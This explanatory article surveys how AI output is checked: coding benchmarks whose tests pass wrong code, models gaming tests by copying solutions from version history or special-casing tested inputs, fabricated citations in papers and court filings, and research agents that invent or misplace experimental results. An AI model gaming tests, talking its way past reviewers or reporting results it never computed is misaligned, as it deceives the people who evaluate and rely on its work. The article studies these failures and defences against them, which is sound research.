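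Reports about "broken" benchmarks often don't distinguish between these. In its February audit, OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mainly of the first kind. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. For example, one test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't include.

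The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose to audit, which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently. About 82 of those were faulty, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, and there may be more among the problems that nobody audited. Epoch AI puts the share of invalid problems lower, at 5% to 10%, and adds that code can pass the tests and still introduce new faults that they don't cover.

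When an overly strict test requires something that nobody could work out from the task description, a model that passes it has probably seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

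OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, and engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken.

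That 30% includes tests that are too strict and instructions that omit requirements or mislead, so it isn't a false-pass rate either. The engineers chose weak tests, which let incomplete fixes through, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review did so in 4.1%. The disagreement makes sense because weak tests don't produce the puzzling failures that overly strict ones do, so somebody has to think of the missing test to notice the problem.

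### Tests that accept wrong code

Rajan looked for weak tests by having a language model write wrong fixes that pass them. He gave the model the tests and part of the reference solution for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Rajan then ran each passing fix and the reference solution on further inputs, and counted a task as vulnerable if the two behaved differently.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks were vulnerable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, an average of 57.8% were vulnerable over three runs on the same tests. A false-pass rate measured with one model as the attacker can therefore be far too low for a newer one.

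The 57.8% figure favors the attacker in two ways. It depends on the extract from the reference solution, without which the rate fell to 32%. It also counts fixes that differ from the reference but may be legitimate alternatives. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the task description mentions, the rate was 21.8% with the extract and 10.2% without it.

The comparison with the reference solution also showed that, when the attacker couldn't see that solution, 31% of its supposedly wrong fixes were correct. For a small fault, the shortest program that passes the tests is often the correct one.

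To find out whether wrong code that passes tests is actually submitted, Rajan examined attempts at tasks from SWE-smith, a public collection. Its creators had released 5,016 recorded attempts for training a coding model, keeping each one because it passed the tests. Of the 873 that Rajan checked, 19.4% differed from the reference on a case in the task description. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 6.9% of the 873 wrong, and a second model's review put the plausible range at 6.4% to 10.5%. A model trained on these attempts therefore learns from some wrong programs that passed the tests. No person labelled any of these cases, so the figures depend on the reviewing models' judgement.

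Finished models submitting to a public leaderboard did better. On DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark, a single round of attacks got wrong code past the tests for 9 of 112 tasks. On the other 103 tasks, Rajan compared 1,344 passing submissions from five leading models with the reference solutions and confirmed 12, or 0.9%, as wrong. The procedure was strict, so this is a minimum. The 12 came from eight tasks that the attacks had failed to break, so a failed attack doesn't prove that a task's tests will reject wrong code.

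#### Passes that the programmer didn't earn

A submission can also be correct without showing who solved the problem. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They counted a violation when the record showed that a model had knowingly used a shortcut that affected its grade. The most common shortcut was using the project's version history, which in some tasks still contained the official solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions this way.

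On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. Among the GPT models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

Luo and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because they didn't give every model the same access to the network and the version history. It therefore doesn't establish that models learned to cheat and then stopped. A task also counts as a violation if any of a model's passing attempts contains one, so a model with more attempts has more chances to be counted as violating. And a model that stops copying may fail the task, which removes that task from its tally. This last effect is modest for Anthropic's models, since the rate still fell from 67% to 11% on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed.

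A benchmark score depends heavily on how the scorer treats passes that involve a violation, and readers can't tell from the score alone which rule the scorer used. Fable 5 passed all 49 tasks in its comparison, but only 13 remain if the scorer throws out every task with a violation.

How often a model games its tests depends on the environment as well as the model. Luo and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's o3 gamed 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. The scoring method was visible to the model on the first set, which may explain part of the difference.

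### Hiding the tests

Hiding some tests from the producer is the obvious way to make the arithmetic for random inputs valid again. In ImpossibleBench, this nearly eliminated violations, but it also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks, probably because programmers learn from tests what a program should do. Letting the models read the tests but not change them brought those scores back up. It also stopped the models from tampering with the tests, but not from writing programs that treat the tested inputs specially.

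Held-out tests are better at catching memorised answers than at catching failures on inputs that both test sets rarely cover. Gabor and colleagues reserved up to ten tests for each problem, drawn from the same pool as the visible ones. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed both sets because the pool contained few of the inputs on which they fail. A few genuine solutions failed a held-out test because they were slow or missed an unusual case. SpecBench's hidden tests reveal more because they are a different kind of test from the visible ones.

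Hiding tests also becomes less effective over time. The tests in SWE-bench Verified were hidden during each task, but they came from public projects, and later models had been trained on the solutions. A private test also loses some of its value if the producer is allowed to submit repeatedly and learn each time whether the work passed.

### Isolating the grader

An isolated grader runs where the producer can't reach it and computes the results itself. Thaman compared an ordinary environment with a hardened one, which had stricter checks, protected files and less access to material outside the task. The share of runs with a shortcut fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the models could evidently do most of the work without shortcuts.

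Blocking one shortcut may leave another open. After one repair by Luo and colleagues, the known shortcut no longer worked, but the protected solution could still be reached another way. They therefore test each repair by retrying the old shortcut and then having models attempt the task afresh. After the final repairs in three case studies, no attempt reached the protected material and every pass was legitimate. This result covers only three cases, and a future model may find a shortcut that these attempts missed.

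Isolating a test protects it from interference, but wrong code can still pass if the test checks too little. After engineers had spent 404 hours repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Rajan still got wrong code past the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One of the wrong programs that passed had a security option that rejected only the two inputs used in the tests.

### Review by another model

Model reviewers' accuracy has varied widely between tests. Gabor and colleagues found GPT-5 very accurate on clear problems, with one false alarm and no known misses. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of violations on the short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Length probably explains much of the difference. A hard-coded answer is easier to spot in a single page of code than among changes to several files of a large project. Some models also explained a violation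 as keeping the program compatible with older versions, and the reviewer accepted the explanation.

The accuracy figures may also be too high. Gabor and colleagues had only 12 confirmed cases, and people mainly reviewed submissions that some detector had already flagged, so a violation that escaped every detector would not count as a miss. Luo and colleagues' reviewers matched human judgement in all 31 runs on which two people agreed, but those two people had looked at 39 runs, and the eight they disagreed on were presumably the difficult ones.

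If 10% of passing programs are gamed, and a reviewer catches half of them without wrongly flagging any others, about 5% of the programs it approves are still gamed. That is a useful improvement but far from hard evidence. Reading the model's written reasoning can also help catch gamed programs, but it has the same limitation. Among the models in Thaman's study that showed their reasoning, only 72% of shortcuts came with an explicit explanation.

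A model is more useful when it proposes something that a computer can then run. Rajan had a model write new tests to block known wrong fixes, and 62% of the tests with a clear outcome rejected the reference solution. A second model judged whether each test would block its target, and 30 of the 61 favourable verdicts that Rajan could check by running the code were wrong. A good test accepts the reference solution and rejects the wrong fix, so running each test on both programs identifies the good ones.

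Researchers can use the same idea to test a grader before anyone tries to game it. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, damaged them in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and gave them to the graders. Thirty-five graders accepted nothing clearly wrong. One of the other five accepted results that were missing the locations it was supposed to check. An AI agent had spent up to an hour per task looking for shortcuts, but it found none in the four of these five tasks that it finished.

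## Fabricated citations in papers and court filings

A reference is simpler to check than a program, because the work it names either exists or doesn't. References are therefore a good way to measure how often language models' fabrications get into print. Two audits published in 2026 each checked around 100 million references, but their totals differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

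### How a model invents a reference

A language model writes a reference like any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. It was trained on so many references that it has learnt their form almost perfectly. If a student asks for a source on the mistakes of novice programmers, the model may start with a surname common in the field, then add a title made of the field's usual words, a well-known conference and a page range of about the right length. Each choice is reasonable given the ones before it, but nothing in the procedure requires an article with all these details to exist.

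A model usually cites a very famous paper correctly, because the paper's title follows its authors' names so often in the training text. With an obscure paper, it can get several details wrong. If a model gets each of five details right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, only 59% of its references are entirely correct.

*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) gives examples of fabricated citations from published papers on computing education. One reference, to "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", places the article at page 36 of a 2020 conference volume. No article starts on that page, and no paper has that title. Another reference has the correct title, conference and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) of a paper about AI-written code, but lists as authors three prominent researchers who didn't write the paper. *HalluCitation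 Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports a reference to a preprint whose number ended in 12345.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that when a name in an invented reference matches a real researcher, that researcher has on average 68.8% more publications than the authors in comparable real references. One would expect this if the model picks names that appear often in its training data.

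Many AI systems now search a database or the web first and give the results to the model. Copying a title from a search result is much more reliable than reconstructing one from training. But the model may still write a reference without searching, invent one when the search finds nothing suitable, or combine one record's title with another's authors. The database may also be wrong, so a model can copy an entry accurately and still cite a work that doesn't exist. For example, Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, listed a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" from a 2024 conference that had published no such paper.

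Models apparently produce false references much less often than they used to. Zhao and colleagues summarise experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which 19.9% to 91.4% of model-written references were false, depending on the model and the task. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a *Nature* report on researchers who tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, using prompts that had exposed older models' flaws. The newest models almost never cited a non-existent source. However, the researchers' analysis is a blog post without peer review, and many people still use older models.

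### What a successful lookup proves

A reference alone doesn't show that its source exists, because a model can produce one for any claim. The published work is a witness in the earlier sense, because inspecting it settles that the reference is real. The usual checks differ in how close they come to inspecting the work itself.

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
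| The reference looks right | Nothing | Everything |
| Its DOI works | Some work has that DOI | It may be a different work |
| A search engine lists the title | Somebody has listed or cited that title | The work may not exist |
| The publisher or court has the work, with the same authors and date | The work exists | It may not support the sentence |
| A competent reader finds the claim in the work | The work makes the claim | The claim may be false |

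A failed lookup is less conclusive than a successful one, because the work may be in a catalogue that nobody searched. However, some invented references are detailed enough to refute. A conference volume has a complete table of contents, so if a reference gives page 974 as a paper's first page and no paper starts there, that detail is certainly false. A reference with only a surname and a year would be harder to disprove.

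Checking references with a search engine is also becoming less reliable. Once a paper with an invented reference is online, automated indexes may list that reference as a separate entry. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of titles that Google Scholar lists as cited works but that match no real publication. An author who searches for such a title will find an entry that exists only because someone else cited the invented work earlier.

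### Counting fabricated references

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, audited 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They kept the 97.1 million references that had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and compared each reference with the record under that identifier. Software discarded mismatches caused by formatting, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, discarded those caused by loosely worded titles, such as "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", a careless abbreviation of a much longer real title. The software then searched four databases for the remaining titles. It classified a title found under a different identifier as an ordinary error and a title it couldn't find as a fabrication.

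This procedure found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports a 12-fold increase in two years. That figure appears to refer to the number of fabricated references per paper, since the share of papers affected rose about tenfold.

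Three reviewers examined 500 entries without knowing the software's verdict and judged that 91% of the references it called fabricated really were. The reviewers agreed with each other only moderately, and nobody measured how many fabrications the software missed.

The audit probably missed most fabricated citations. It excluded every reference without a PubMed identifier, 23% of the total, and most of the fabricated ones were probably in that group. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so the audit could include it only if another work's identifier had become attached to it.

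Zhao and colleagues checked references by title, so they didn't need identifiers. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections: the preprint servers arXiv and bioRxiv, the social science archive SSRN, and a 10% sample of recent papers from PubMed Central, the archive Topaz and colleagues had used. They looked up each title in two large databases, removed web pages and other non-academic sources, and searched Google Scholar for the titles they still couldn't find.

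Some real references fail such a search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so Zhao and colleagues used the failure rate from before language models were widespread as a baseline. If five references in a thousand failed then and nine fail now, they attribute the extra four to hallucination. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming the trend continued to December, they estimate 146,932 non-existent citations for 2025. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the non-existent citations estimated for August.

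This method can't identify which references are fabricated, and it works only if nothing else made titles harder to find. If authors had started to cite more obscure reports, for example, the excess would include those too. But independent evidence supports attributing the excess to language models, since it is larger in papers and fields whose prose has more signs of AI writing. The estimate may also be too low, because Zhao and colleagues accept a title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so a fabricated title that enough papers have cited counts as real.

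Both audits cover PubMed Central papers from a few months apart, so comparing them shows how much the method matters. In late 2025 Topaz and colleagues found about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or 0.013% of references at roughly 39 checked references per paper. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for August, about 20 times as high.

#### Smaller counts, checked by hand

Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language processing. They considered only references that mentioned an ACL venue or arXiv, since good catalogues exist for both. Their software flagged a cited title if no catalogue entry was at least 90% similar, so a 60-character title could have six wrong characters and still match. They then checked by hand the 2,950 papers with a flagged reference,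 stopping at the first fabrication in each. They found fabricated references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At the last conference in the set, 3.7% of papers had at least one.

Denny and colleagues checked 113,588 references in computing education papers published since 2021. Automatic matching left 464 suspicious ones, and repeated manual searches confirmed 30 as fabricated, in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. Many of the others had missing authors or an unusual format. In an earlier step, the researchers inspected 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match. In 229 of these, the printed reference was fine but the publisher's database had garbled it. One database entry had split the surname Chesñevar in two.

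| Study | What counts as fabricated | How the study decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | A title that is in none of four databases, attached to a PubMed identifier | Software, with a sample checked by people | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Untraceable titles above the earlier baseline | Statistical estimate | About 146,900 references in 2025 |
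| Sakai and colleagues | No such work, or at least two key details wrong | People check every flagged paper | 295 papers |
| Denny and colleagues | Demonstrably invented details, even with a real title | People check every candidate | 30 references in 14 papers |

The studies also disagree about references that combine a real title with invented authors. Zhao and colleagues regard them as a minor problem. But of the 30 references that Denny and colleagues confirmed as fabricated, 13 were wholly invented and 17 had a real title with false details, including at least one false author. A check that looks only for the title would pass all 17. Denny and colleagues had picked about half of their candidates because the authors looked wrong, so their sample overstates how common such references are.

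All four studies find a steep rise, but none shows how a particular reference came about. Topaz and colleagues say that deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which sell fake research articles, could also be causes. Sakai and colleagues add that an author may have copied a false entry from a database without using AI.

#### Why reviewers miss them

Most of the affected papers contain only one or two invented references among several dozen real ones. If one reference out of 40 is invented, a reviewer who checks five has a one-in-eight chance of finding it. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations got past arXiv's moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. When they followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals, 85.3% of the suspect references were still in the published versions. Journals in the top tenth by impact did better than the rest, but among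 mid-ranked journals the rate had no clear relation to standing.

### Court filings

When a court filing contains a false reference, the opposing side has a reason to look it up. Hicks (2026) recounts the best-known case in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited many cases ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote that a "fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

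Large firms have had the same trouble. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent New York firm, acknowledged AI-generated errors in a motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. The case database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, lists two fabricated cases, a false quotation and a misrepresented case in the motion. It also records that the opposing lawyers had noticed the errors, and that the firm apologised and filed corrected papers.

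The database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't attempt to cover every fake citation. A false case that nobody noticed, or that the lawyers corrected before the judge addressed it, may not appear.

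Charlotin's quarterly counts fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter when Robert's article appeared. Charlotin credits better models and tools. That may well be right, and it fits the finding that the newest models rarely invent sources. But the latest figures could still grow as he finds more decisions. Counts of decisions also lag behind the filings, and calculating an error rate would require knowing how many filings people write with AI.

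National counts are harder to interpret. Canada had 104 such decisions in 2025 and 146 from January to 24 September 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026), which concludes that growth isn't slowing. But annual totals can rise even while quarterly numbers are falling. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

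Litigants who represent themselves filed the fabricated citations in 83% of the Canadian decisions, and in 60% of the American cases in an analysis by the company LawDistrict. They have less to lose professionally than lawyers and less practice in looking up cases.

### Penalties for false references

Institutions have begun to penalise fabricated references. Badalova and Mayr (2026) report in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that the organisers of ACL's 2026 conference found citations to non-existent literature in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks, and issued a statement on rejecting such papers without review. Denny and colleagues describe several other policies. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computing research, may retract a paper over integrity problems caused by AI, and some computing education venues reject papers with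 fabricated references outright. One journal forbids the authors to resubmit the work. arXiv has proposed lengthy bans, and The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that arXiv has already introduced some sanctions.

Courts impose penalties too, but unevenly. In Canada, 23% of the decisions led to a severe sanction, 42% to a warning and 35% to no recorded sanction. One US state has changed its court rules so that filers must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

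Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties for authors, because a false entry can come from a database that the author had reason to trust. They would rather give authors a tool to check their references before submission. Their argument is somewhat persuasive for a single bad entry, but an author who had opened the cited work could not have made the mistake. A penalty that ignores intent gives authors a reason to open the works they cite, and editors don't have to work out what the author intended or what the software did.

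### What detection tools catch and wrongly flag

Checking references by machine is easy when the reference is clean and the field is well indexed. Badalova and Mayr tested five public tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found 71 sound and 33 problematic, counting wrong DOIs and mismatched authors as problems as well as invented works. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio for a reference that the tool accepts, calculated from their counts.

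| Tool | Problems caught, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 | Likelihood ratio when accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 16 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 8.6 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 5.0 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 0.9 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 1.6 |

Acceptance by RefChecker is fairly good evidence that a reference is sound, although RefChecker's score depends on a single miss, and a second miss would have halved it. Acceptance by HalRef was no evidence of soundness in this test, because HalRef accepted problematic references about as often as sound ones.

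The false alarms are a bigger obstacle to everyday use. At these rates, RefChecker would flag about 20 references in a paper with 40 correct ones. HalluCiteChecker would flag about 11, the fewest of any tool, but it missed nearly half of the problems. An editor who gets 20 false warnings per paper will soon stop reading them. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to garbled text from PDF files, incomplete databases and sensitivity to formatting, and recommend that a person check every flagged reference. The test covered only three documents, one of which supplied 26 of the 33 problems, so the rates could easily differ elsewhere.

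Papers with several flagged references are more likely to contain a fabrication than papers with one. In the study by Sakai and colleagues, about 5% of papers with a single flagged reference contained a fabrication, compared with 77% of those with four or more. An editor could therefore start with the papers that have four or more flags, but in this study that would have found only 59 of the 295 papers with fabrications.

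### Real works cited for claims they don't make

A reference can pass all of these checks and still mislead. Suppose a paper cites a genuine trial as evidence that a drug prevents strokes in young adults, but the trial's patients were all over 70. The title, authors and DOI are correct, and a database lookup succeeds. Only someone who reads the trial will notice the problem, and even then two readers may disagree about how far its results apply to younger people.

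LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors in court filings by type. According to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*, 53% were invented cases, 26% were real cases that the filing misrepresented, and 20% were false quotations. False quotations are easier to catch than misrepresentations, because a computer can search the real opinion for the quoted words, while somebody has to understand both the opinion and the filing's argument to spot a misrepresentation.

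These shares cover only the errors that courts noticed, so they probably understate misrepresentation. If courts caught nine in ten invented cases but only one in five misrepresented ones, there would be more than twice as many misrepresentations as inventions. Zhao and colleagues believe that the misuse of real works is also more common than fabrication in science, though they didn't measure it. People also misrepresented sources long before language models. Denny and colleagues cite a 2021 study of computing education which found that authors did not always represent their sources' conclusions accurately. An audit of AI's contribution would therefore need a baseline, as the count of missing titles did.

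If a paper contains an invented reference, its other references deserve particular suspicion. Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in such papers also lean towards prominent authors, which suggests that a model proposed many of them too. Authors who didn't notice that one source doesn't exist may not have read the others.

The best-known error rate for systems that search before they answer comes from law. Magesh and colleagues, in a 2025 article that UNC Law Library cites, found that leading AI legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve real documents. These figures include answers that misstate the law or cite a real case that doesn't support them, so they don't measure how often the tools invent cases. The tools are also older than the models that reportedly no longer invent references, and the newest systems may do better.

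The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the legal study counts faulty answers and the fabrication studies count false references. Still, search helps far more with fabricated references than with real ones that don't support the sentence citing them. A system that copies the correct title and authors from a database record has a reference that exists. Whether the work supports the sentence depends on how well the system interprets it, which a lookup doesn't test. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports one legal scholar's warning that the risks of using AI in litigation now go beyond hallucinations, even as the number of court cases with AI errors falls.

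## Invented data and records of origin

A table of measurements is usually harder to check than a reference, because the reader can look up the work a reference names but has nothing to compare the table with. In November 2023, the Italian researchers Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare showed in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that a language model could fill such a table in minutes. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for the results of a clinical trial that nobody had carried out.

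The imaginary trial compared two operations for keratoconus, which thins the cornea. One replaces the full thickness of the cornea and the other only its front layers. According to Hanson, in *AI’s data fakery is ‘scary’, but the problem is already huge*, the researchers specified values that would make the full-thickness operation look worse, and GPT-4 created patient records to match. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, points out that a real trial of 77 participants found in 2010 that the two operations give similar results up to two years after surgery.

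### What forensic reviewers look for

Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester, and his colleague Zewen Lu examined the dataset for the journal *Nature*. They found patients whose names didn't match their recorded sex, and no connection between eyesight before and after surgery. A blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, adds that no values were missing, that suspiciously many patients were 17 years old, and that some had routine surgery at weekends. The blogger wouldn't expect eyesight before and after surgery to be strongly connected even in real patients, so reviewers can disagree about what counts as a flaw.

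Each of these checks compares the table with something the reviewer knows about real data. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* provides another example, 6,166 openly artificial records of surgical patients that GPT-4o produced. Heights ranged from 150 to 199 cm with an average of 174.5, and weights from 45 to 149 kg with an average of 97.4. Both averages are almost exactly in the middle of their ranges, as are those for age and length of operation. This suggests that the program picked values evenly across each range, whereas real heights cluster around the average.

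The body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) is clearer evidence that the data were invented. The highest value, 66.2, matches a patient of 149 kg and 150 cm, and the lowest, 11.4, matches one of 45 kg and 199 cm. So the heaviest patients were apparently as likely to be short as tall, which isn't true of real people. One more sentence in the prompt might have fixed this.

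In 2023, Wilkinson and Taloni disagreed about whether forgers would bother using GPT. Wilkinson told Hanson that every GPT dataset he had examined was poor, and that most people who fabricate data wouldn't know what to ask for. Taloni replied, in effect, that his team had used one simple prompt and that a real forger could correct the flaws with more prompts.

In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025), Taloni, Coco and seven co-authors had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for three imaginary eye studies. Of the 304 checks they ran, 103 found signs of fabrication. They then built a customised version of GPT-4o with detailed instructions for avoiding such signs. Its 12 datasets failed only 14 of 304 checks, and four of them passed the whole examination as authentic.

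If four forgeries out of 12 pass, the likelihood ratio of a pass is at most 3, even if every genuine dataset passes. A forger who can run the same checks will do better, because he can discard the eight failures and submit one of the four that passed. The sample is small, and these forgers were experts who had designed the checks, but once somebody has written the instructions, later forgers won't need that expertise.

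### The limit of statistical checks

Better checks can't catch every forged table. Suppose a forger's program produces each table D with the same probability, P(D), as a real study would. The likelihood ratio for any table is then P(D) ÷ P(D), or 1, so no test on the table alone can distinguish real from forged.

In practice the forger doesn't know P exactly, and reviewers can exploit whatever he has overlooked, especially if he doesn't know which checks they use. But reviewers don't know P exactly either, partly because they don't know how well the treatment works, which the trial is meant to measure.

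A formal proof contains everything needed to check it, but whether a measurement is true depends on what happened in a clinic or on a computer, which the table only reports. *Phantom Evidence* argues that later processing adds no information about the world, so making data verifiable means protecting the original record.

### Agents that report experiments they did not run

An AI system may have produced even the original record. A research agent is a language model that plans an experiment, writes and runs the code, and reports the results. When the code fails, the agent can invent the results.

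In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ten machine learning research tasks. In eight of them, the reported results came from made-up or placeholder data. The execution log of one run showed that the agent had failed to get the experiment working and generated simulated results instead. Fabrication persisted even when the instructions explicitly forbade it.

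Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were the judges and could read the code and logs. Chen and colleagues compared the judges' scores for qualities such as clarity and soundness with those of ten human experts. The judges differed from the experts about as much as the experts differed from each other. This doesn't confirm the eight individual verdicts of fabrication, and the researchers chose the ten tasks by hand, so the 80% is a rough figure for one agent from early 2025.

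Some of the fabrications were visible in the papers themselves. A human reviewer noticed that random guessing had scored 0.65 on a test where it should have scored about 0.5. Like the weekend surgery, this was a mistake that a more careful forger would avoid.

A result file doesn't prove that an agent computed the results in it. *PRBench* (2026), in which agents try to reproduce physics papers, describes agents that wrote plausible simulation code, ran into errors, and then filled the required files with hard-coded values or fitted curves. The files had the right format, but in one case several key results were wrong by orders of magnitude.

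An agent can also invent only the inputs to an analysis. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was pooling results from earlier studies but couldn't read one source's tables because they were images. The tool that fetched the page returned a message saying it could not "fabricate or estimate these numbers." The agent then calculated numbers from assumed baselines and reported effects with confidence intervals, as if they came from measured data. The paper calls such cases rare, and calls this one borderline because the agent had labelled the step a reconstruction.

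AI agents differ greatly in how often their papers disagree with their own files. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 39 computer science papers each, and pairs of researchers compared every paper with the agent's files. They found mismatches in 5% of papers by Codex with GPT-5.4, 31% by Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and 77% by Kimi Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Zhang and colleagues call all of these mismatches fabricated results, even when a paper only describes different settings from those in the code.

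An automatic reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, while human submissions to a leading conference averaged 5.42. When AI reviewers could also inspect the files, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85.

Checking during the research also helps. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which a supervising agent, instructed to double-check its subordinates, caught all five known cases in which they had invented or misrepresented results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though none of the claims could be verified. Claimed and verified success matched only when the system required evidence before accepting a claim.

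### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

*Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine newer agents, each of which wrote follow-up papers to 15 recent scientific papers. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check. A submission failed if it missed any one of its criteria, about 18 on average, so those that failed did not necessarily contain invented results. One recorded fault was a claim of ten repeated runs when the agent had done nine.

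In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) investigated where the numbers in these papers came from. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and set aside 45 that weren't results. Of the other 211, the agent's files supported 158. Another 47 were misplaced, meaning they were in the files but belonged to something else, and only six were missing. Because the sample contained too many easily confirmed numbers, the researchers also calculated a weighted figure, estimating that 81% of unsupported numbers were misplaced.

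One paper, for example, reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57 for a quantum circuit, but the 1.57 in the agent's files was a running time in seconds. Another presented a standard deviation as an average error.

Searching the files for a reported number is a poor check. It accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the numbers slightly, 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files, because large result files contain so many.

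Their own checker also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were right. But it certified only about a third of the sound numbers, so a missing certificate is little reason to suspect a number. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognised nearly all the sound numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones.

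All these methods rely on the agent's result files. If an agent invents a figure and saves it in a file, as in *PRBench*, the figure counts as supported. The original judge looked for hard-coded values and found them in only about 1% of its checks, which suggests such inventions were rare in this benchmark.

That judge was a language model too, GPT-6 Astra, which was one of the nine contestants and wrote 11 of the 21 submissions that passed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions again, and it passed 12 where Astra had passed six, so the pass rate depends heavily on the judge. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's agents and the open-weight ones in the same order, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking.

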